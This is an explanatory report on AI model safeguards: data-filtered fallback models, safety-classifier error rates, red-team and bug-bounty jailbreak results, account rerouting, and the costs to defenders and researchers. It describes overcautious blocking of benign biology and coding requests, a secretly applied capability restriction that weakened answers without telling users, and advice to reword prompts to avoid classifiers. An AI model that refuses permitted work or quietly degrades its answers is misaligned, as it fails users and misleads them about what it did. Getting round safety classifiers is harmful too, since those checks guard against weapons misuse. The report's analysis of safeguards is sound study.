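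| Web search or an uploaded paper | Supplies facts the model may be too weak to use | Supplies facts the model may be strong enough to use |
| Skills such as hacking | Works if tests show a clear gap | Little evidence, and hard to separate from programming |
| Cost and lead time | Very low if an older model is available | A new training run, planned in advance |
| Ageing | Falls further behind the main model, or becomes riskier when replaced | Can be repeated for each new model, but better reasoning may make up for missing facts |

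Filtering looks least promising for hacking. Someone who can find and fix a bug has most of the skills needed to exploit one, and developers want their models to be good at fixing bugs. GRAM's cybersecurity module held knowledge that the rest of the model lacked, but the researchers measured how well the model predicted text from cybersecurity papers and didn't test whether it could hack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as rudeness. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, and filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak.

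Current fallback models are much weaker than the main models at hacking but only slightly weaker at virology, where the evidence for filtering training data is strongest. A developer could therefore keep sending cybersecurity requests to an older model and send biology requests to one trained on filtered data.

The choice also depends on whether the developer reroutes single requests or whole accounts. If only a harmless virology question that triggered a classifier is rerouted, an older model would often serve the user better, because virology is what a data-filtered model is worst at. If the developer reroutes everything an account sends, the case for a data-filtered model is stronger. A wrongly flagged biologist would lose help with virology but still have a strong model for writing grant applications and analysing data. An older model would give them weaker help with all of that work.

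### Whether developers use filtered models this way

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that any of its fallback models was trained without hazardous data. The closest existing examples are biology models for scientists. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of its training data, and that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Anyone can download these models, so their developers can't reroute or ban a user.

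Developers might still have filtered a fallback model's training data to some extent. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of a downloadable model it released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), and has hinted that it did something similar for GPT-4o. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering explain precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a fallback model's safety comes from its limited general capability and how much from a lack of hazardous knowledge.

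Filtering "for safety" can leave dangerous science in the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content. Detection tailored to individual harms is planned for future models.

### What small models cannot show

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers stopped training the unfiltered version when it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. Three teams independently found that filtering had stronger effects in larger models, which is encouraging, but the trend may not continue. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses could be enough to teach them the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective beyond some size.

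The tests are also much easier than the tasks that worry developers. Most measure multiple-choice answers or text prediction. A filtered model that fails a virology quiz might still be useful on a long laboratory project, where much of the work is planning, data analysis and finding mistakes. None of the experiments gave a model web search and several days to work. The closest was the test that supplied abstracts, in which filtering alone was not an effective safeguard.

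A frontier model may even be able to work out facts missing from its training data. Scientists had to discover those facts in the first place, and AI systems now make discoveries too. A reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that removing the data would still help, because the model would first have to spend computation rediscovering virology or read millions of tokens about it. That would slow an attacker down and make the attempt easier to notice, but nobody has measured by how much.

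It is also unclear how filtering interacts with post-training. Roland and colleagues say post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training, which any fallback model would need.

A developer could answer many of these questions by training two large models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, then having biologists use them, along with web search, on a long project. Few organisations outside the biggest AI companies could afford this. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that those companies have the resources to filter their data, but "who knows if they do it."

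## Error rates of safety classifiers in tests

If the safety classifier misses a dangerous request, the main model answers it, so having a less capable or data-filtered fallback model doesn't help. Most figures on how often classifiers miss such requests come from tests by the companies that built them. In a test, the company knows which examples are dangerous, so it can count both the ones the classifier misses and the harmless ones it flags. Nobody can do this for live traffic, where a missed attack looks like any other request. But test results depend heavily on which examples the company chose.

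### How a threshold trades one error for the other

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system flags the request. Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Flag every score above | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
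|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 85 | 60 | 59% |
| 20 | 97 | 250 | 28% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 catches 37 more dangerous requests but flags 240 more harmless ones. The classifier distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones equally well in all three rows. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 works like the bottom row.

Precision also depends on the share of test requests that are dangerous. If the test had only ten dangerous requests alongside the same 1,000 harmless ones, precision at the middle threshold would fall from 59% to about 12%.

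### The monitor behind GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI chose high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision" for the system that rerouted Codex users and selected accounts for review. The second of the system's two stages, the reasoning monitor, got these results on a test of difficult examples:

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

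About 63% of the prompts that the monitor flagged did not belong in the restricted categories, and it missed about 22% of the prompts that did. It missed about 11% of the dangerous answers, and about 76% of the answers it flagged were mistakes.

Codex users experienced different error rates from those in this test. OpenAI built the test partly from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and added borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand. Ordinary traffic has many more easy cases, so the monitor should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless requests there. But dangerous requests are also much rarer there, which lowers precision. Precision in ordinary traffic could therefore be above or below 37%.

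Readers also cannot calculate from these figures what share of harmless prompts the monitor flagged, because OpenAI did not publish the mix of dangerous and harmless prompts. The monitor must have flagged about a third of the harmless prompts if 20% of all prompts were dangerous, but only about 7% if 5% were.

The first stage, a topic classifier, catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content, and the second, a monitor, catches 77.8% of dangerous prompts. Multiplying these rates gives about 70%, but this is not a reliable estimate for the whole system because the 90% refers to all cybersecurity content, most of which is harmless. The topic classifier may catch nearly all requests for working malware, which are probably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than a vague question about office Wi-Fi. It may do much worse on attacks disguised as another subject.

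The 70% figure also doesn't account for the monitor's check of the answer, which can catch attacks that the prompt check missed. Only about 2.5% of dangerous exchanges would escape both checks if the monitor's errors on prompts and answers were independent, but they probably aren't, since a disguise that works on the prompt may carry over to the answer. OpenAI would have to test the two stages together on dangerous conversations to get a reliable figure.

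### What red teams found

OpenAI's red teams spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, plus 14 that worked on at least four of the six test requests. They spent the other 2,151 hours looking for individual dangerous examples that the monitor missed, and reported 279, of which experts confirmed 132.

That is an average of one complete universal jailbreak per 229 hours and one confirmed miss per 16 hours. The teams differed widely in skill, and the better ones found universal jailbreaks faster while the weaker ones reported none. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set when the testers could try each request up to 200 times.

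OpenAI did not delay the release over these results. It argued that the monitor was only one of several safeguards and that someone who jailbroke the model could still be caught later. This argument is stronger if attackers need dozens of attempts per request than if they succeed within a few.

Anthropic's testers had less success with Fable 5. Anthropic says an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief initial test. If testers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as OpenAI's red teams, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would have been about 1%. Fable 5's safeguards may therefore be harder to break than the Codex monitor, but the testers, the tasks and the definition of success all differed.

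The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. The company found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable 5.1's help with that of a less capable model. There is little other evidence on what an attacker can do with a strong, restricted model and a weaker one together. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own. That would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but confirming this would require testing the weaker model alone.

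Two other companies tested Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

OpenAI hired four private companies to attack GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how much it damaged the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, including some that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One part of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with the more than 700,000 OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6. These figures don't show which model was tested more, because the Astra figure is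 a partial count and OpenAI's attacking models had become more efficient.

### Fewer missed requests, more refusals

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, provides the clearest example of the trade-off. It asked two OpenAI models the BioTIER questions with the models' safeguards on.

| Model | Refused, of requests it should refuse | Allowed, of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
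| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused (17% compared with 34%), but it also refused nearly five times as many benign requests (4.7% compared with 1%).

A refusal in this test could come from the model itself or from a classifier. SecureBio also counted replies that avoided the question without openly refusing. The answers that got through varied in how dangerous they were, so halving their number doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

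OpenAI's own biology tests measured the models without their classifiers. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every row.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: answered safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use: answered safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign: not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, safety improved and unnecessary refusals rose slightly, as in SecureBio's test. But Astra does better than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in all three rows. Moving a threshold alone can't do that, so OpenAI must also have made the model better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

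Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful and benign requests covering 16 subjects in seven languages. With no special instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the benign ones. Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers, so the 0.34% doesn't include benign requests that a classifier would have blocked or rerouted.

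Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers separately. They caught essentially all the harmful examples, so the test is now too easy to reveal their remaining weaknesses. To measure false positives, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from older Claude models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had given Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

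ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. A post by Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell quotes Anthropic's more precise promise that users of its coding tool would see "around 60% fewer interventions per session". Interventions aren't always mistakes, and Anthropic had also changed its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, so some of the reduction probably comes from looser rules rather than more accurate classification. A 60% reduction could also mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%, which would affect programmers very differently.

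According to Anthropic, the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If all the requests that the new version stopped flagging were harmless, at most about 15% of the old version's flags were correct. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new version missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the system less safe.

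In an independent test, Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with its original safeguards on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the combined score was 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped Fable 5 from answering at least 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average across all subjects can therefore hide a very high false positive rate in one of them.

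### The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Running a classifier on every request takes computing power, which limits how thorough the checks can be. In 2025, Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, named after the written rules, or "constitution", behind them. Anthropic reported that in automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unprotected Claude model, compared with 4.4% against one with the classifiers.

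This protection increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23%, and the system refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper by Anthropic researchers, acknowledges that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy. Other designs at the time needed similar amounts of extra computation. According to Anthropic, using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%. Its researchers were looking for ways to reuse calculations that the main model was already doing.

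The table below shows four versions of the classifiers, using the later paper's comparison. That comparison sets the older system's computation at 100.

| Version | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a more expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
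| Final version, which reuses the main model's calculations | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The second version more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computation. The third version avoided most of that increase by running the more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a, less intensive one had flagged. Anthropic points out that the first classifier can produce many false positives without causing as many refusals, because a flag leads to a second check. In the final version, the first check flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary by the United Nations University. The system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, so the second check clears about 99 of every 100 flags.

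The final version of the classifiers uses about 29 times less compute than the previous generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a figure of 40 times less, which is relative to the compute-heavy second version. If the previous generation still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the final version adds less than 1%.

Refusals fell by about a third between the two generations, from 0.073% to 0.05%, based on the researchers' new measurement of the previous generation for the latest paper. Using the original figure of 0.38% instead would overstate the reduction at almost nine-tenths. The final version refuses slightly more than the one before it, but it costs less and appears to protect better.

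Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version. No attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found serious weaknesses at about a quarter of the previous generation's rate, but the new rate seems to be based on a single weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, and one more would have doubled it.

Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests, is close to the false positive rate. Heavy users are more likely to encounter a mistake. If mistakes were random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being wrongly refused at least once. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mostly on people who work in the restricted subjects.

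The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to the classifiers that reroute Fable 5's users. Anthropic's older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 launched with safeguards covering most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Classifiers that use less compute make it practical to check all that traffic, but they don't make it any easier to distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

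### Why the results can't be ranked

Anthropic's classifiers caught almost every harmful cybersecurity example in its test, while OpenAI's monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts. These results can't be compared directly because OpenAI deliberately filled its test with past failures and borderline cases, and the two companies classify some requests differently, such as requests to analyse malware.

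Tests also differ in whether they measure errors per prompt, answer, exchange or session. A long coding session gives a classifier many more chances to make a mistake than a single question does, so a classifier that errs in 1% of sessions could be more accurate than one that errs on 0.5% of requests.

Comparing two systems fairly requires using the same examples, labels and units for both, as in SecureBio's test of the two OpenAI models. Even then, one system may catch more attacks only because its threshold for flagging requests is lower. Testers can correct for this by adjusting the thresholds until both systems flag the same share of harmless requests, then comparing how many dangerous ones each catches. Outsiders usually can't do this because they see only whether a request was blocked, not the score behind the decision.

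### What the restrictions cost defenders

False positive rates leave out much of the burden on legitimate users. When a classifier stops a penetration tester from writing an exploit, the developer may count this as a success because its rules restrict exploit writing for everyone without trusted access. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, blocked penetration tests also don't count as false positives. A classifier that followed these rules perfectly would have no false positives but would still make the model useless to many defenders.

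OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its more permissive setting for verified defenders, measure this drawback better. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

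For an ordinary user, Astra is therefore slightly less useful than its predecessor at both tasks, despite being much better at hacking. A defender without trusted access can ask it to explain a flaw but will rarely get the small exploit that shows whether the flaw matters. This can slow repairs, because security teams often have more reported flaws than they can fix and need to know which ones an attacker could use.

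Both models completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws when they used Daybreak Blue. The setting keeps some restrictions, though. On a separate test covering a wider range of cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with it. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the setting stays within its intended limits. Some of the other 96.5% may be legitimate defensive work, and the completion rate alone doesn't show which requests OpenAI is right to refuse.

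## Rerouting in everyday use: how often it happens and what it costs

Classifier tests can't show how often rerouting interrupts ordinary work, because testers choose the requests. Once a system is live, the company can count how often it reroutes people, and users can complain about mistakes. Complaints reveal what kinds of mistakes happen, but they are a poor guide to how common those mistakes are, because people who get the model they asked for rarely post about it.

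### Codex users who found GPT-5.2 in their logs

On 12 February 2026, a programmer with a paid Codex plan noticed that Codex had become much slower since the morning. The programmer turned on Codex's logs, found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. A commenter later reported that the rerouting had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

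Some of these cases may have come from a software bug rather than the classifier's judgement. In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users by mistake and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. These posts are anonymous, and OpenAI said only that it expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

Rerouting applied to whole accounts, so one wrongly flagged request could affect many others. If one of a developer's 200 daily requests looked like an attack, GPT-5.2 could answer all 200, and the next day's requests too, until the developer got the stronger model back.

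OpenAI's plan to use request-level checks in most cases would therefore help legitimate users a lot, but also some attackers. Someone who splits an attack into 200 innocent-looking steps would lose the stronger model only for the step the classifier flagged. This may be why OpenAI has kept some account-level measures, such as temporary loss of API access.

Complaints about Codex continued into the summer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes interrupted sessions and flagged accounts among security professionals, engineers who keep websites running, and even game designers. After an update on 9 July, Codex's safety system mistook ordinary uploads of code to private storage for attempts to steal data. An earlier post on the same blog, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), advises flagged users to check which model is answering and to reword prompts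 that sound related to security, though an attacker could do the same.

### Why "less than 5% of sessions" is misleading

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But it had set them to catch almost all biology requests, so they triggered far more often for biologists.

Suppose that 3% of sessions are about biology, and that Anthropic reroutes 95% of those and 1.5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sessions, it reroutes 285 of the 300 biology sessions and about 145 of the other 9,700. The average is 4.3%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but two-thirds of the rerouted sessions come from the 3% that are about biology. (These shares are invented, as Anthropic's launch figure doesn't separate subjects.)

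Outside testers found the same kind of variation. Before Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from other testers, including those behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents.

| Test | Share of tasks rerouted or refused |
|---|---|
| Realistic office work (GDPval-AA) | 2% |
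| Artificial Analysis's overall index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% |
| Long agent tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Each of these rates depends on the mix of tasks, so none is the "true" rate. The 2% that Artificial Analysis measured on office work is probably closest to what an accountant would experience, while a virologist should expect a rate closer to the one in the bottom row.

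Agents' Last Exam also gives some idea of how rerouting affects the quality of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. The weaker model may not account for the whole difference, because the classifiers picked out science questions, which may have been harder.

### What researchers complained about

Security researchers began complaining within a day of the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security group X-Force said that Fable 5 rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo found that just asking for secure code could lead to a downgrade. Programmers who respond to this mistake by no longer asking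 for secure code may end up with code that is easier to attack.

Suiche thought the filter mostly looked for keywords, according to AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails*. Anthropic's classifiers are AI models trained on examples, but one that flags almost anything related to cybersecurity would look much like a keyword filter to users. Suiche also called the problem understandable so soon after launch.

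Even school-level biology questions could trigger the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" caused a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was worried about medical research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post by Neyshabur: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

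Anthropic had expected these complaints. It argued that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers, which would have denied the model to everyone else too. This is a reasonable defence of rerouting biology questions to a good fallback model, but it is less convincing for programmers, many of whom had bought access to Fable 5 for the kind of work that the cybersecurity classifier kept interrupting.

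### The restriction users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that applied without notice to users. On page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness at developing frontier language models, for example at building the infrastructure used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it.

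Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As with the 5% average, a small overall share can obscure a much larger effect on some users. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would make the share smaller, but the effect could still be a serious problem for them.

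Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. It wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later said that, for national security reasons, Anthropic also didn't want Claude to optimise chips made by adversaries of the United States (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

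Anthropic said it kept the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Willison (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but argues that Anthropic should drop the whole category of restrictions.

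*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay critical of the policy, explains the technical argument for secrecy in more detail. Some automated jailbreak methods try many prompts and keep the ones that don't trigger a notice. Without a notice, these methods would have to detect a slightly worse answer, which is much harder. But if this argument is right, it should apply even more strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose to notify users.

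The objections to secrecy were stronger. A user who doesn't know about a false positive can't report it, so Anthropic would have lost feedback that helps it correct mistakes like the one about protein. Users would also suspect, whenever an answer about machine learning disappointed them, that Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. The essay describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the restriction.

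Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, nevertheless accepts that Anthropic was within its power to use visible fallbacks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, also calls the restriction legitimate and the original secrecy a serious mistake.

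Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after launch. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the estimate of 0.03% may have been too low for the visible version. In a comment on the essay, one user described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

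### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, two days after the reversal, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the US export order. Users could no longer use Fable 5 at all, even for work that had never triggered a classifier.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Assuming Fable 5 would have been used equally often each day, the withdrawal affected as many sessions as rerouting 5% of sessions would in 380 days. Customers who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer for access to return. Mythos 5 returned at first only for a set of US organisations, so international partners in Anthropic's programme for defenders remained without it.

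The order followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, but security experts disputed how dangerous the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged harmless coding more often. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could be enough to trigger a block or a fallback. Both words are common in ordinary programming, and "unsafe" is a keyword in Rust. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 was still blocking basic biology questions.

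Moussouris had warned that fixing such jailbreaks would slow defenders down, and Luta Security argued after the return that it had: "our defense must move slower than the other team." The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had itself found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so an attacker blocked by the new classifier could use one of those. The classifier's main benefit may have been helping to persuade the government to lift the order, which mattered a great deal to users who had no access at all.

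### The August update

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in fallbacks from its retrained biology classifier in two ways. Its 7 August announcement applied the figure to biology fallbacks in general, whereas its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch came from everyday questions and 200 from professional research. If the update removed 85% of the first group and none of the second, 320 would remain, a reduction of 68%. With research fallbacks unchanged, an 85% reduction overall would be possible only if they had made up at most 15% of the total.

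The difference hardly matters to someone reading a blood test result, but it affects estimates of the overall rerouting rate. In the earlier example, an 85% reduction in all biology fallbacks would lower the average across all sessions from 4.3% to about 1.9%, though a professional biologist might notice no improvement.

Neither description shows whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many dangerous requests each version caught in the same test set.

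For programmers, Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, cut cybersecurity interventions by 60%. However, Anthropic still tells users of Fable models, including the newer Fable 5.2, to "expect high fallback rates" even on routine cybersecurity tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on such work, so a security team may do better to start with Opus 5.

### Why these rates can't show how much harm was prevented

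The share of sessions rerouted doesn't show how many of the rerouted users are dangerous. If Anthropic reroutes 4.3% of sessions, one in a hundred of the rerouted users might be planning an attack, or one in a million. The rate can also fall either because the classifier flags fewer harmless sessions or because it misses more dangerous ones.

Even a correct count of rerouted attackers wouldn't be enough to measure the safeguards' effect. Some rerouted attackers might get most of the help they wanted from Opus 4.8 or another company's model, while others might give up. Some attackers may never try Fable 5 because they have heard about the safeguards, so they don't appear in the data.

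The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that rerouting works. Righetti's highest estimate was a 1% annual chance that a lone attacker with AI coaching would start an epidemic if there were no further safeguards. Even at that rate, a year without such an epidemic would be 99% likely if rerouting did nothing. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used or whether a safeguard made the attack less damaging.

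A company could get a good estimate of how much rerouting hurts legitimate users by randomly sending some harmless requests to the fallback model and comparing the results with those from the usual model. Measuring the safeguard's full effect would normally require switching it off for a random group of users, which no responsible company would do with a safeguard against biological weapons.

### Delays, bills and stored conversations

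Safeguards can interrupt a task as well as weaken the answer. OpenAI warned before launching GPT-6 Astra that its safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that ChatGPT and Codex may prompt the user to review the flagged action, while in the API the task stops. A pause is a minor nuisance to someone watching the screen, but it could waste eight hours if an agent is working overnight.

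Rerouting can also make it unclear which model produced a result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches in a separate log rather than in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to learn which results came from Opus 4.8. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that scientists record every fallback and repeat important analyses, which adds to the cost of using the model.

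Users may also pay for a request that Fable refuses to answer. Under the rules that Anthropic published for its Fable models, the charge depends on when the block happens and why:

| When the block happens | What the user pays for |
|---|---|
| Before any answer, for cybersecurity | Nothing for the blocked request |
| Before any answer, for biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model's abilities | The blocked request |
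| Partway through an answer | The input and the text already written |
| After a switch to an Opus model | The Opus answer, charged separately |

Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose to charge in the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier still has a higher rate.

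Charging for blocked prompts probably won't deter a serious attacker. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 blocked prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $50. A scientist who uploads 100,000 tokens of research papers could pay about $1 for a single mistaken block, plus the cost of the Opus answer. Anthropic credits users for some of the extra processing caused by the switch, but they still pay for mistaken blocks.

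Privacy was a larger concern for some organisations. Anthropic required 30-day storage of all Fable 5 conversations, including those of business customers, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. It promised not to train models on this data and to log all human access to it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, still declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because doing so would have meant handing over its secret questions.

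Anthropic has since developed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer's staff do any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses, but not individual subscribers, can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without the 30-day storage.

### Who can get the restrictions lifted

Trusted access is meant to reduce all these problems for people with a good reason to do restricted work. This table shows the main programmes. The entries for Anthropic are as of September 2026.

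| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Looser cybersecurity restrictions | Approved people, services and organisations |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Specialist cybersecurity models | Users with a separate approval |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Fewer cybersecurity blocks on some Opus and Sonnet models | Vetted defenders |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research | A first group of participants, by invitation |
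| Claude Security | Mythos 5.1 scans of a customer's own code, with suggested fixes | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan |

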